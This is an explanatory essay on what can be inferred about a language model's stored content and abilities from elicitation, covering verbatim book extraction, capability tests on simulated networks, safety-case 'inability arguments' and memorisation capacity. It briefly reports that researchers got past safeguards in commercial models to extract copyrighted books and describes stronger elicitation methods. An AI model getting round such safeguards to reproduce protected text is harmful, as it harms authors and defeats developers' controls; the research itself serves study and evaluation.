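# Inferring what a neural network stores from what can be elicited from it

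## Language models and the two arguments about what they store

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, that a developer has trained on text so that it can continue or answer other text. The model retains information from its training text, but nobody can open the file and look that information up. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that even the people who built a model typically don't know which pieces of information it retains or where, whereas one can point to the 1s and 0s that hold a document on an ordinary computer. People who want to know what a model holds therefore try to bring it out, which is called elicitation, and then reason from what they get.

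If an attempt to elicit something from a language model succeeds, the usual conclusion is that the model had stored it all along. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of a Harry Potter novel, got nearly the whole book back, and concluded that the model had memorised it. If the attempt fails, one might conclude that the model never stored what was sought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set three OpenAI models to attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt, even with its cyber safeguards switched off. One might conclude that it lacks the skill.

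Both conclusions may well be right, but each needs premises beyond the result itself. Knowing a little about how these models work helps to identify those premises.

### How a model turns weights into text

A model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion of them. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, called the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". The model computes these probabilities through successive layers of intermediate numbers, called internal states, which change with the prompt while the weights stay the same.

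The weights yield only probabilities. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time (small differences between machines aside). Sampled decoding draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. The probability of getting a particular passage $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place:

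$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks fast as a passage gets longer. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage comes out whole only about once in 200 runs, and a 100-token passage about once in 38,000. A training passage is therefore called "memorised", in the technical sense, when the model gives it a probability too high to be explained by chance and general skill with language. Greedy decoding can miss such passages. If a different token is slightly more probable at one point, greedy decoding picks that token and the output diverges from the passage, even though sampling would produce the passage fairly often.

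A developer can also train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. This changes the weights, so the model tested afterwards is, strictly, not the original model.

Most people use language models only through products, to which the developer has added hidden instructions, filters that block some outputs, and often a web search. A filter may withhold a passage that the weights store, and a search may supply one that they don't, so a product's output can mislead researchers about what the model stores. This is one reason researchers who study storage like to use open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download and run without these additions.

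### Ways of eliciting, from weak to strong

Some procedures press much harder than others. Roughly in order of power, they are:

1. A plain question, or the opening of a text for the model to continue.
2. A more careful prompt, for instance one with worked examples or an instruction to break the task into steps.
3. Repeated sampling: running the same prompt many times and keeping the best result. A passage with a probability of 0.1% per run has about a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 1,000 runs.
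4. Tools and a scaffold, meaning a program around the model that lets it run commands, look at the results and try again, often over millions of tokens.
5. An optimised prompt, which an automatic search finds by looking for whatever input makes the wanted output likely. The search can go through ordinary words or through soft tokens, lists of numbers that stand in for the numbers representing a word.
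6. Fine-tuning on examples of the task.
7. Reading the internal states, usually with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict something from them (say, whether a sentence is true).

The order is approximate. Reading internal states comes last because it can detect information that never reaches the output, but fine-tuning is probably the more thorough test for a long practical task like breaking into a computer network. The last two items, and the most effective versions of the fifth, usually require access to the weights, which outsiders often don't have.

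Capability tests show how much the elicitation procedure matters. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, raised the top score on a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, from 0.05 to 1.00 with better tools and a better-designed agent. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* estimates that elicitation techniques yield gains comparable to those from five to twenty times more computing power in training. A larger token allowance also helps. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only when models could use 10 million tokens or more per task.

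A stronger procedure finds more of what a model stores, but it can also produce results that don't come from what the model stores. Repeated sampling allows lucky guesses. Someone guessing blindly at a four-option question, with ten tries and credit for the best, gets it right 94% of the time. A scaffold with internet access can look up the answer, and an optimised prompt can contain it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a sentence that a basketball player first spoke in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. Fine-tuning can teach the model what it is supposed to reveal, and a probe may also have learned the answer from its own training examples.

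The working definition of elicitation in AISI's protocol covers experiments that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. Separating unlocking from enhancing is unnecessary for estimating what a malicious user could do with a model, since the harm is the same either way, but it is essential for determining what was in the weights before the experiment.

### The forward argument: from output to storage

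Let O be whatever came out: a passage, a fact, a successful attack. The forward argument goes from "it was elicited" to "it is stored in the weights". With nothing left implicit, it runs:

1. An elicitation procedure, applied to the model, produced O.
2. O did not come about by chance.
3. The procedure did not supply O.
4. The model did not work O out from other stored material or fetch it from outside.
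5. Therefore, O is stored in the weights.

This is an argument by elimination, but brief statements of it tend not to rule out the alternatives. Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, in a passage that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues quote, say that memorised content which comes out of a model must be in its parameters (its weights) because "there is nowhere else it could be". That is nearly true by definition, because it is about content already known to be memorised. An output of unknown origin could instead have come from the prompt or a search engine. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, whom the same paper quotes, says more carefully that storage is "the only possible explanation" when the extracted piece is sufficiently large and unique. Size and uniqueness make premises 2 and 4 believable, because nobody produces a long stretch of a particular novel by luck or by reasoning.

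Premise 3 fails most plainly when a user asks a chatbot to repeat a paragraph, because the chatbot can do so whether or not the paragraph was in its training data. Premise 4 is the one that misleads people about facts and arithmetic. A model that correctly multiplies two seven-digit numbers without a calculator has almost certainly computed the product using a method stored in its weights, rather than retrieved a stored answer.

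When the argument is about an ability, O is a performance, and the conclusion is that the weights hold the ability behind it. In the other Zero Energy results, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three models, solved the range in all 12 of its runs, which luck can't explain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that internet access was off throughout, so the model did not look up a solution online. But a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The argument still supports the claim that the model can take over a network from a foothold, but premise 3 is in doubt for the claim that it can get in from outside, because the procedure supplied part of that result. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

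### The converse argument: from failure to absence

The converse argument, from "it could not be elicited" to "it is not stored in the weights", is shorter:

1. An elicitation procedure, applied to the model, failed to produce O.
2. Had O been stored in the weights, the procedure would probably have produced it.
3. Therefore, O is probably not stored in the weights.

Premise 1 is documented. Premise 2 is about the procedure's detection rate, which is the probability that it succeeds when the content is stored. A failed test alone gives no information about that rate. Strictly, the conclusion also depends on how likely storage was before the test.

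GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed a range that the two newer models completed, so the test was passable. But Thesis9 reports that AISI allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, which amounts to not asserting premise 2. AISI had good reason to be cautious. On an earlier range called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI found that no model it tested could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, and would have been wrong about the ability of those that finished with a larger budget.

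Text extraction has the same problem. Lemley and Cooper tried the Harry Potter procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, and got only plausible invented text in a similar style. They decline to conclude from this kind of failure that the model has not memorised the text. But the output named the book's hero, James Stark, whose name was not in the prompt. The same run therefore failed to extract the text but gave fairly good evidence that the model stores at least one fact about the book, so it matters a good deal what one takes O to be.

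Developers nonetheless have to draw converse conclusions, since they must decide what is safe to release. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls the standard form an "inability argument". Testers pick tasks that any dangerous use of the model would require, fine-tune the model to do them, and observe that it still can't. The whole argument depends on one of its listed premises, that fine-tuning reliably elicits the relevant abilities, which is premise 2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains a recent decision of this kind. The company treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. Its grounds are specific weaknesses found across its evaluations. These are better evidence than a string of failures alone, but they still come from what the model did under those tests.

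Critics of this reasoning mostly challenge premise 2. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that evaluations observe behaviour on specific tasks, whereas the safety claim is that an internal capability is absent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for listing its elicitation methods without showing that they match what an attacker would try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim with no stated elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. This seems right, and it applies to reported successes as much as to failures.

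*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) starts from the familiar point that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and concludes that capability is "elicited, not intrinsic". If that were literally true, there would be no fact about the bare model for either argument to establish. Lemley and Cooper, by contrast, hold that memorised text is either in the weights or not, regardless of whether anyone can extract it. The two positions may be compatible, because one is about skills and the other is about passages of text, but that depends on what "stored" means.

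### Where people use the arguments

Researchers who study extraction try to get a model to output specific training text exactly or nearly so. They rely on the forward argument, especially in disputes over privacy and copyright. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities use the forward argument when a model performs the task being tested, and developers use the converse to argue that a model is not dangerous. In unlearning, developers change a trained model to remove some content, then cite its failure to produce that content as proof of removal. Critics try to get the content back out and argue forward from any success. Researchers who probe for factual knowledge question a model or read its internal states, and argue in both directions about which facts it holds.

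## What "stored in the weights" can mean

Disagreements about what a model holds are hard to settle partly because researchers use "stored" in at least five senses:

1. Compression. Someone who has the weights can describe the content in fewer bits than someone who doesn't.
2. Probability. Given an ordinary prompt, such as the text that comes just before, the model gives the content a high probability. In careful work this means higher than for comparable text that was not in its training data.
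3. Recovery. A procedure with stated limits on its effort, and on what the prompt may contain, gets the content out.
4. Dependence. The weights would be noticeably different if the content had been absent from training. ("Noticeably" is needed because almost any change to the training data alters the weights a little.)
5. Knowledge. The model can use the content across tasks, for instance to answer differently worded questions about it or as a step in reasoning.

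"Memorised", in its technical use, belongs to the probability sense. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes it from recovery, since memorisation is a fact about the model and extraction is a fact about its outputs. All five senses may well apply to a page of a famous novel, which is probably why people get by with one word, but in other cases only some of them apply.

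### Where the senses disagree

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text, so that a text with probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits. This works even for text the model has never seen. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so that naming 50 of them outright takes about 850 bits. If a model gives each token of a 50-token sentence written after training about a 1-in-16 chance, the sentence takes about 200 bits. The model saves about 650 bits because its weights encode a lot about English.

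Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with this by subtracting whatever a second model, the reference, can save too. In practice they estimate:

$$\text{memorised bits}(x) \approx \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

Morris and colleagues call this remainder "unintended memorization" and count the rest as generalisation. After the subtraction, compression and raised probability are nearly the same, but the result depends on the choice of reference model. For real text, they used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the same texts. A famous speech that both models could recite would therefore score about zero for unintended memorization.

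Training can make a passage more probable without making it recoverable in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared 50-token passages from books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with passages from matched documents outside it. For some books, a passage counts as memorised at a probability as low as $10^{-27}$, because the comparison passages don't reach even that. This is an average of about 29% per token, which would be high for text the model had never seen. But a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would probably not have produced the passage once. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

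The weights can also depend on a text that nobody recovers. Morris and colleagues distinguished training texts from unseen ones using only how well the model predicted them. In some cases this method scored 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, even though the model completed none of the training texts when given their openings.

A model can also complete a passage word for word when its training data contained no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model produced word for word from the first. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. This is weak evidence of recovery without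 dependence, because near-duplicates or shorter fragments of many sequences had survived the deletion. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the sequences were also predictable, such as counting. The 40% therefore mostly shows that a model can depend on a passage's content without depending on any one copy of it, so a claim about dependence has to specify whether it means the content or a particular copy.

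Knowledge is different again. Llama's failed attempt at *Sandman Slim* produced the hero's name but not the book's text. A model might equally recite a paragraph and be unable to answer a question about it. (A benchmark called WikiProfile measures encoding and knowledge separately.)

Which sense matters depends on the question. Privacy disputes are often about recovery, since a phone number that nobody can extract does no harm. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also want to know about recovery, within the limits of an attacker's resources. A developer who says that a model has unlearned something may be claiming the absence of dependence, meaning that the model is now as if it had never seen the content. A failed attempt at recovery is much weaker evidence for that claim than it looks.

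### Three hard cases

Cases simpler than language models make it easier to see what each sense of "stored" requires. Three such cases are a novel in an encrypted file whose key is missing, a product that a pocket calculator has never computed, and a book in a library that holds every possible book.

| | Encrypted novel | Calculator's product | Book in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | In principle only | Yes, but any other calculator saves as much | No |
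| Probability | No | High, but no higher than for any other product | No |
| Recovery | Only with the key | Yes | Only with an address as long as the book |
| Dependence | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge | No | For further arithmetic at most | No |

The encrypted file would be different if the novel were different, and the file plus a 256-bit key determines every word, so the file stores the novel in the mathematical sense. Without the key, a reader would have to search up to $2^{256}$ possible keys, which is infeasible. Whether the file contains the novel therefore depends on whether one counts all information or only information that a reader with limited computing power can use. Morris and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote.

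Suppose someone then finds the key and decrypts the novel. The novel can't have come from the key, because 32 bytes can't hold a novel. But this reasoning depends on the key being short. In a one-time pad, the key is random and as long as the message. The encrypted file alone then reveals nothing about the novel except its length, and for any other novel of that length, there is a key that would decrypt the file to it. Similarly, a six-word prompt that yields a chapter can't have supplied its text, but a prompt as long as the chapter might have.

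The calculator will correctly multiply 4,817,263 by 7,590,418 even if nobody has ever asked it to, because it stores a method for multiplying. It is hard to say that it stored the answer, since there are about 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, far too many for a table in a pocket calculator, and its designers never had this pair in mind. The comparison with matched content that Cooper and colleagues require gives the right result here, because the calculator does equally well on every other product.

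The library in Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel" holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and 25 different symbols. To pick out one book, a visitor needs an address of about 760 kilobytes, which is as much information as a book can hold, so a visitor who could supply the address would already have the book. The library would be exactly the same if the book's author had never lived. It passes only the test that some input yields the book.

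Language models pass this test about as easily. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many common architectures, including GPT-type transformers, can produce any output if given the right input. The result holds regardless of training, for all weights except a vanishingly small set (one of measure zero), so it should also hold for the random weights a network has before training. If "some input yields it" were enough for storage, an untrained network would already store the Harry Potter novels and every recipe for a nerve agent.

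The theorem concerns inputs made of arbitrary numbers, as soft tokens are, not only words that someone could type. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that the input may be infeasible to find. For both reasons, the definition of recovery needs limits. One proposed limit, adversarial compression, requires the prompt to be shorter than the text it elicits.

### Stored items and abilities

Philosophers have long made a similar distinction between having an answer and having a way to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a few of a person's beliefs can be at the front of the mind at any one time. The others are usually called dispositional beliefs. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished these from mere dispositions to believe. Someone who learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia believes it even while asleep. The same person will immediately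 say yes if asked whether 7,418 is more than 62 plus 95, but probably didn't believe it until the question came up. Before then, the person only had the ability to form that belief.

A language model that correctly names the older of two actors may have stored the comparison, or it may have stored their birth dates and compared them. The output looks the same in both cases. Premise 4 of the forward argument, that the model did not work the answer out from other stored material, is meant to separate them. The difference matters in practice because removing the comparison from the weights achieves little if both dates remain.

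For abilities, the more useful precedent comes from linguistics. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, distinguished competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, which is the actual use of the language. Chomsky describes competence as a system of generative processes. It can't be a list of sentences, since a speaker can produce and understand indefinitely many new ones. Performance is evidence of competence, but it also reflects memory limits, distraction and slips.

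One of Chomsky's examples begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The phrase follows the English rules for relative clauses, which most speakers use without trouble, but they stumble over it because it overloads their memory. Inferring that they don't know the rules would be making the converse argument with a false second premise, because a person who knows the rules can easily fail this test. Chomsky adds that speakers may be wrong about their own competence. There is no obvious reason to trust a model's description of its abilities more than a speaker's.

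Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance doesn't transfer perfectly to neural networks. He could set memory limits aside as irrelevant to grammar because he had a fairly definite idea of what a grammar is. Nobody has a comparable theory of breaking into computer networks. If a model succeeds at that with 30 million tokens and fails with 10 million, it seems reasonable to say either that the smaller allowance hindered its performance or that it has the ability only in a slow and expensive form.

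This suggests a way to reconcile the claim in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that capability is "elicited, not intrinsic" with Lemley and Cooper's view that there is a fact about what the weights hold. A glass is fragile because of its structure, even if nobody ever drops it, but calling it fragile assumes a certain force of impact. Similarly, it can be a fact about a set of weights that a model using them would usually get through a given computer network with certain tools and a certain budget. The ability is relative to those conditions, and it exists even if nobody ever runs the test.

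### How much the weights can hold

Compression is the easiest of the five senses to measure, and Morris and colleagues used it to estimate how much a model can store in total. They trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model could predict it only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. They trained models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of these sequences, and each time calculated how many bits the trained model saved.

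The saving grew with the size of the dataset until it reached a ceiling, which they took as the model's capacity. This capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. The largest model in their main results, with 6.86 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no capacity.

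When trained on real text, the models memorised individual samples until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on patterns shared by many texts. Once the training set was large enough, they completed texts from it at almost the same rate as texts outside it. Morris and colleagues attribute all the remaining successful completions to generalisation. They had carefully removed duplicates from the text, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to a novel that appears many times in a training set.

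For a model with 8 billion parameters, the sum is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights have about 0.002 bits of capacity per training token. Even if each token carried only one bit, the training set would contain more than 500 times as much information as the weights could hold.

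Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same basic method and got about 0.8, which would give the 8-billion-parameter model about 0.8 gigabytes. Their models were much smaller, with two layers and roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and had to learn a random label for each group of four random tokens. They also trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and strong weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero. Both tend to discourage memorisation, so a lower number is to be expected, though the study doesn't show how much of the gap they explain. An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Morris and colleagues cite, was around 2 bits per parameter.

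All of these numbers describe what a particular kind of training stored, and better training might store more. Lemley and Cooper caution that the 3.6-bit figure comes from small models trained very differently from commercial ones. Even if the true capacity were ten times higher, though, the training set would still be more than 50 times too big to fit in the weights, under the same assumption.

We can infer very little about any particular book from the average, however. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 31 gigabytes, or roughly 70,000 times the plain text of the first Harry Potter novel. The writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning an image that has lost detail through compression. Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Lemley and Cooper quote, accept the comparison but add that some parts are not blurry at all.

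### The dispute over "store" and "contain"

Lemley and Cooper defend the word "store" as "not merely metaphorical" and correct in a technical sense. The weights determine the model's probabilities, and information theory can measure how much those probabilities reveal about a text. They say explicitly that they do not mean the model keeps separate copies laid out as in a database. A German and an English court have reached opposite results on the separate question of whether a memorised text counts as a copy in law. Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, so his choice of word is hard to attribute to hostility towards them.

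Liu and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Google, are more cautious. In a footnote, they say that by "memorization" they don't mean that a model "contains" its training data in the sense that someone could retrieve any piece of it at will without special software or algorithms. Taken literally, this is compatible with what Lemley and Cooper say. The capacity figures already rule out retrieving arbitrary training text, and nobody in the dispute seems to think it's possible. The condition about software doesn't distinguish much, since people say a ZIP file contains documents even though reading them takes software. The two sides also overlap, since Percy Liang of Stanford is an author of both this paper and *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*.

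Other critics object to the inference itself. Lemley and Cooper report that Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan carries information about what the person saw, but a separate system turns it into a recognisable image and may add a lot that wasn't in the scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under study generates the text itself. This seems right for a short prompt and greedy decoding, since a rule that always picks the most probable token can't supply the text of a novel. The comparison fits fine-tuning and probes better, because these methods involve training of their own, which could be a second source of the content.

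## Extracted text: ruling out chance, inference and outside sources

The forward argument is strongest when a model outputs a long stretch of a particular text. Carlini's "only possible explanation" then rules out chance and inference, as long as somebody can say how large and unique a text has to be. Cooper and Grimmelmann's "nowhere else it could be" is meant to rule out outside sources. In the passage that Cooper and colleagues quote, Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a model is "not a magical portal" to a parallel universe, meaning that a bare model has only its weights and its prompt to draw on. This is true when a researcher runs the weights on their own computer. But many products can also search the web, and neither phrase rules out text found that way.

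### The 50-token test

In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens from a text, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), and check whether it continues with the other 50 (the target, about 37 words). Most earlier studies used greedy decoding, so each attempt gave a yes or a no. Cooper and colleagues instead used a measure proposed by Hayes and colleagues, the probability that the model would produce the exact target if it sampled its output. For a 100-token sequence $z$, this probability, $p_z$, is the product of the probabilities of the 50 target tokens.

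The sampling rule selects from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so $p_z$ is zero if any token of the target falls outside them. Computing $p_z$ doesn't require generating text, because one pass of the whole sequence through the model gives the probability of every target token.

Cooper and colleagues count a target as extracted if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Since $0.871^{50} \approx 0.1\%$, a 50-token target meets this threshold only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%. A model that averaged 20% per token on an unfamiliar novel would produce a given 50-token passage about once in $10^{35}$ attempts. Some targets score far above the threshold. Llama 1 30B, an older Meta model, gave one passage of *The Great Gatsby* a probability of about 35%, so extracting it would take around three attempts.

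To test a whole book, Cooper and colleagues moved the 100-token window forward 10 characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping sequences for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie inside at least one extracted target.

### Chance and predictability

The threshold for inferring memorisation has to be higher than what a model achieves on comparable text it can't have memorised. Random choice is no use as a baseline. Choosing each token at random from 40 options would produce a given 50-token target about once in $10^{80}$ attempts, but language models write fluent English, and a lot of English is predictable.

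Cooper and colleagues therefore ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice passed. The most probable of about 62,000 other passages had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Using 800-token prefixes did not change this result.

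They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It passed in only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These areas contained famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, which were very probably in its training data from other sources.

A model is less likely to complete a long target than a short one without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, so they could check which Wikipedia passages it had seen. With 10-token targets and greedy decoding, the model completed 7.54% of 5,000 passages from its training data. It also completed about 1.84% of 5,000 passages from articles written later, so predictability could account for about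 a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token targets, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later passages, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

The same study replaces the fixed 0.1% threshold with one calculated from the unseen passages, called controls:

1. Collect $N$ controls, selecting them in the same way as the passages under test.
2. Score every control with the same procedure, for instance by its $p_z$.
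3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$, and let $K$ be $\alpha(N+1)$ rounded down.
4. Take the $K$-th highest control score as the threshold, and call a passage memorised only if it scores higher.

If a tested passage is unseen and comes from the same population as the controls, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $N+1$ scores. The chance that it lands in the top $K$ is therefore at most $K/(N+1)$, which is no more than $\alpha$. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

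With 5,000 Wikipedia controls and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. For 10-token targets this was 0.95, so the model had to give the target a probability close to 1. For 50-token targets it was about 0.000009, roughly a hundredth of the fixed threshold of 0.1%. For novels, with controls from later books by the same authors, the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. The fixed threshold is therefore extremely cautious for novels and probably misses a lot of memorised text.

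All of this depends on the controls. If some of them contain training text, the threshold comes out too high and the test misses real memorisation. This happened with 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, and removing them raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. A threshold that is too low is more worrying for the forward argument, because it produces false positives. This happens if the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, for example if someone tests legal boilerplate against controls taken from literary fiction. Sometimes no good control exists. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new ones.

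### Which books the models had memorised

The main study covered 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. Cooper and colleagues picked half of the 200 books at random. The rest were popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

By this test, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, coverage of most books was below 2%. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, too low to suggest that it had memorised whole novels.

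The table shows how coverage falls when one requires a higher probability. All three models trained on Books3.

| Book | Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
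| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Differences between models are evidence about where the text comes from, because every model got the same kind of prefix from the same novel. If the prefixes revealed the continuation, or if the prose were easy to predict, Pythia 12B should also have done fairly well on *Harry Potter*. But Pythia is a much weaker model, so results on Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from models of about the same size allow a better comparison. Coverage was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. That gap is hard to explain unless Llama's weights hold information about the book that the other models' weights lack.

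Longer prefixes extract more of a book's text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage for Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. The longer prefixes seem to help the model retrieve the passage it has stored rather than supply the text themselves, since prefixes of the same length did not raise coverage of *Great Big Beautiful Life*.

High coverage doesn't mean that a model will recite a book from start to finish. The 50-token test also requires the tester to have the book's text already, since half of every sequence is a prompt taken from it. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to get *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run, starting from the six-token prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a decoding procedure that keeps several likely continuations going at once (eight in this case) and ends with the most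 probable. The model generated 50 tokens at a time from at most the latest 3,000 tokens, so the only story text in its context was soon text it had generated itself.

The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics marking, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and the researchers then inserted the next chapter's heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE". These headings were the only text they supplied besides the opening, and are too short to account for the rest of the novel.

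Exact matching counts an extraction as a failure if even one comma differs. In 2026 several of the same researchers published a search method that also counts near-verbatim versions, such as those within five token edits of the target. It uses beam search to find probable versions and gives a lower bound on their combined probability. The method can often extract on the first try a passage that ordinary sampling would produce once in 1,000 attempts, using about as much computation as 20 samples.

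Even so, people can realistically extract much less text than a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above the highest-scoring passage in Dan Brown's later novel. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly come out word for word, or 18.7% if near-verbatim versions count.

### Commercial models and web search

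The experiments so far used open-weight models with no other systems attached. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in the late summer of 2025. They gave each model a sentence or two from the beginning of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They first had to overcome safeguards in two of the models. They measured success by how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that matched exactly or almost exactly.

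For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the shares were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they store. The GPT-4.1 figure reveals especially little about its weights, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments yielded 10% or less.

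Outsiders can't see these models' token probabilities, so they couldn't calculate $p_z$. That hardly matters for text this long, because a model doesn't produce most of a novel by chance, and the prompts contained almost none of it. Retrieval needs more care to rule out, since a product with web search might find a pirated copy and quote from it.

Ahmed and colleagues queried the models through APIs, the interfaces that companies provide for programmers. Web search through an API is usually off unless the programmer turns it on, so retrieval seems unlikely here. This conclusion still requires some trust in the company, because only the company knows exactly what its servers do with a request. A researcher who has the weights can rule out web retrieval by running the model on a computer disconnected from the internet.

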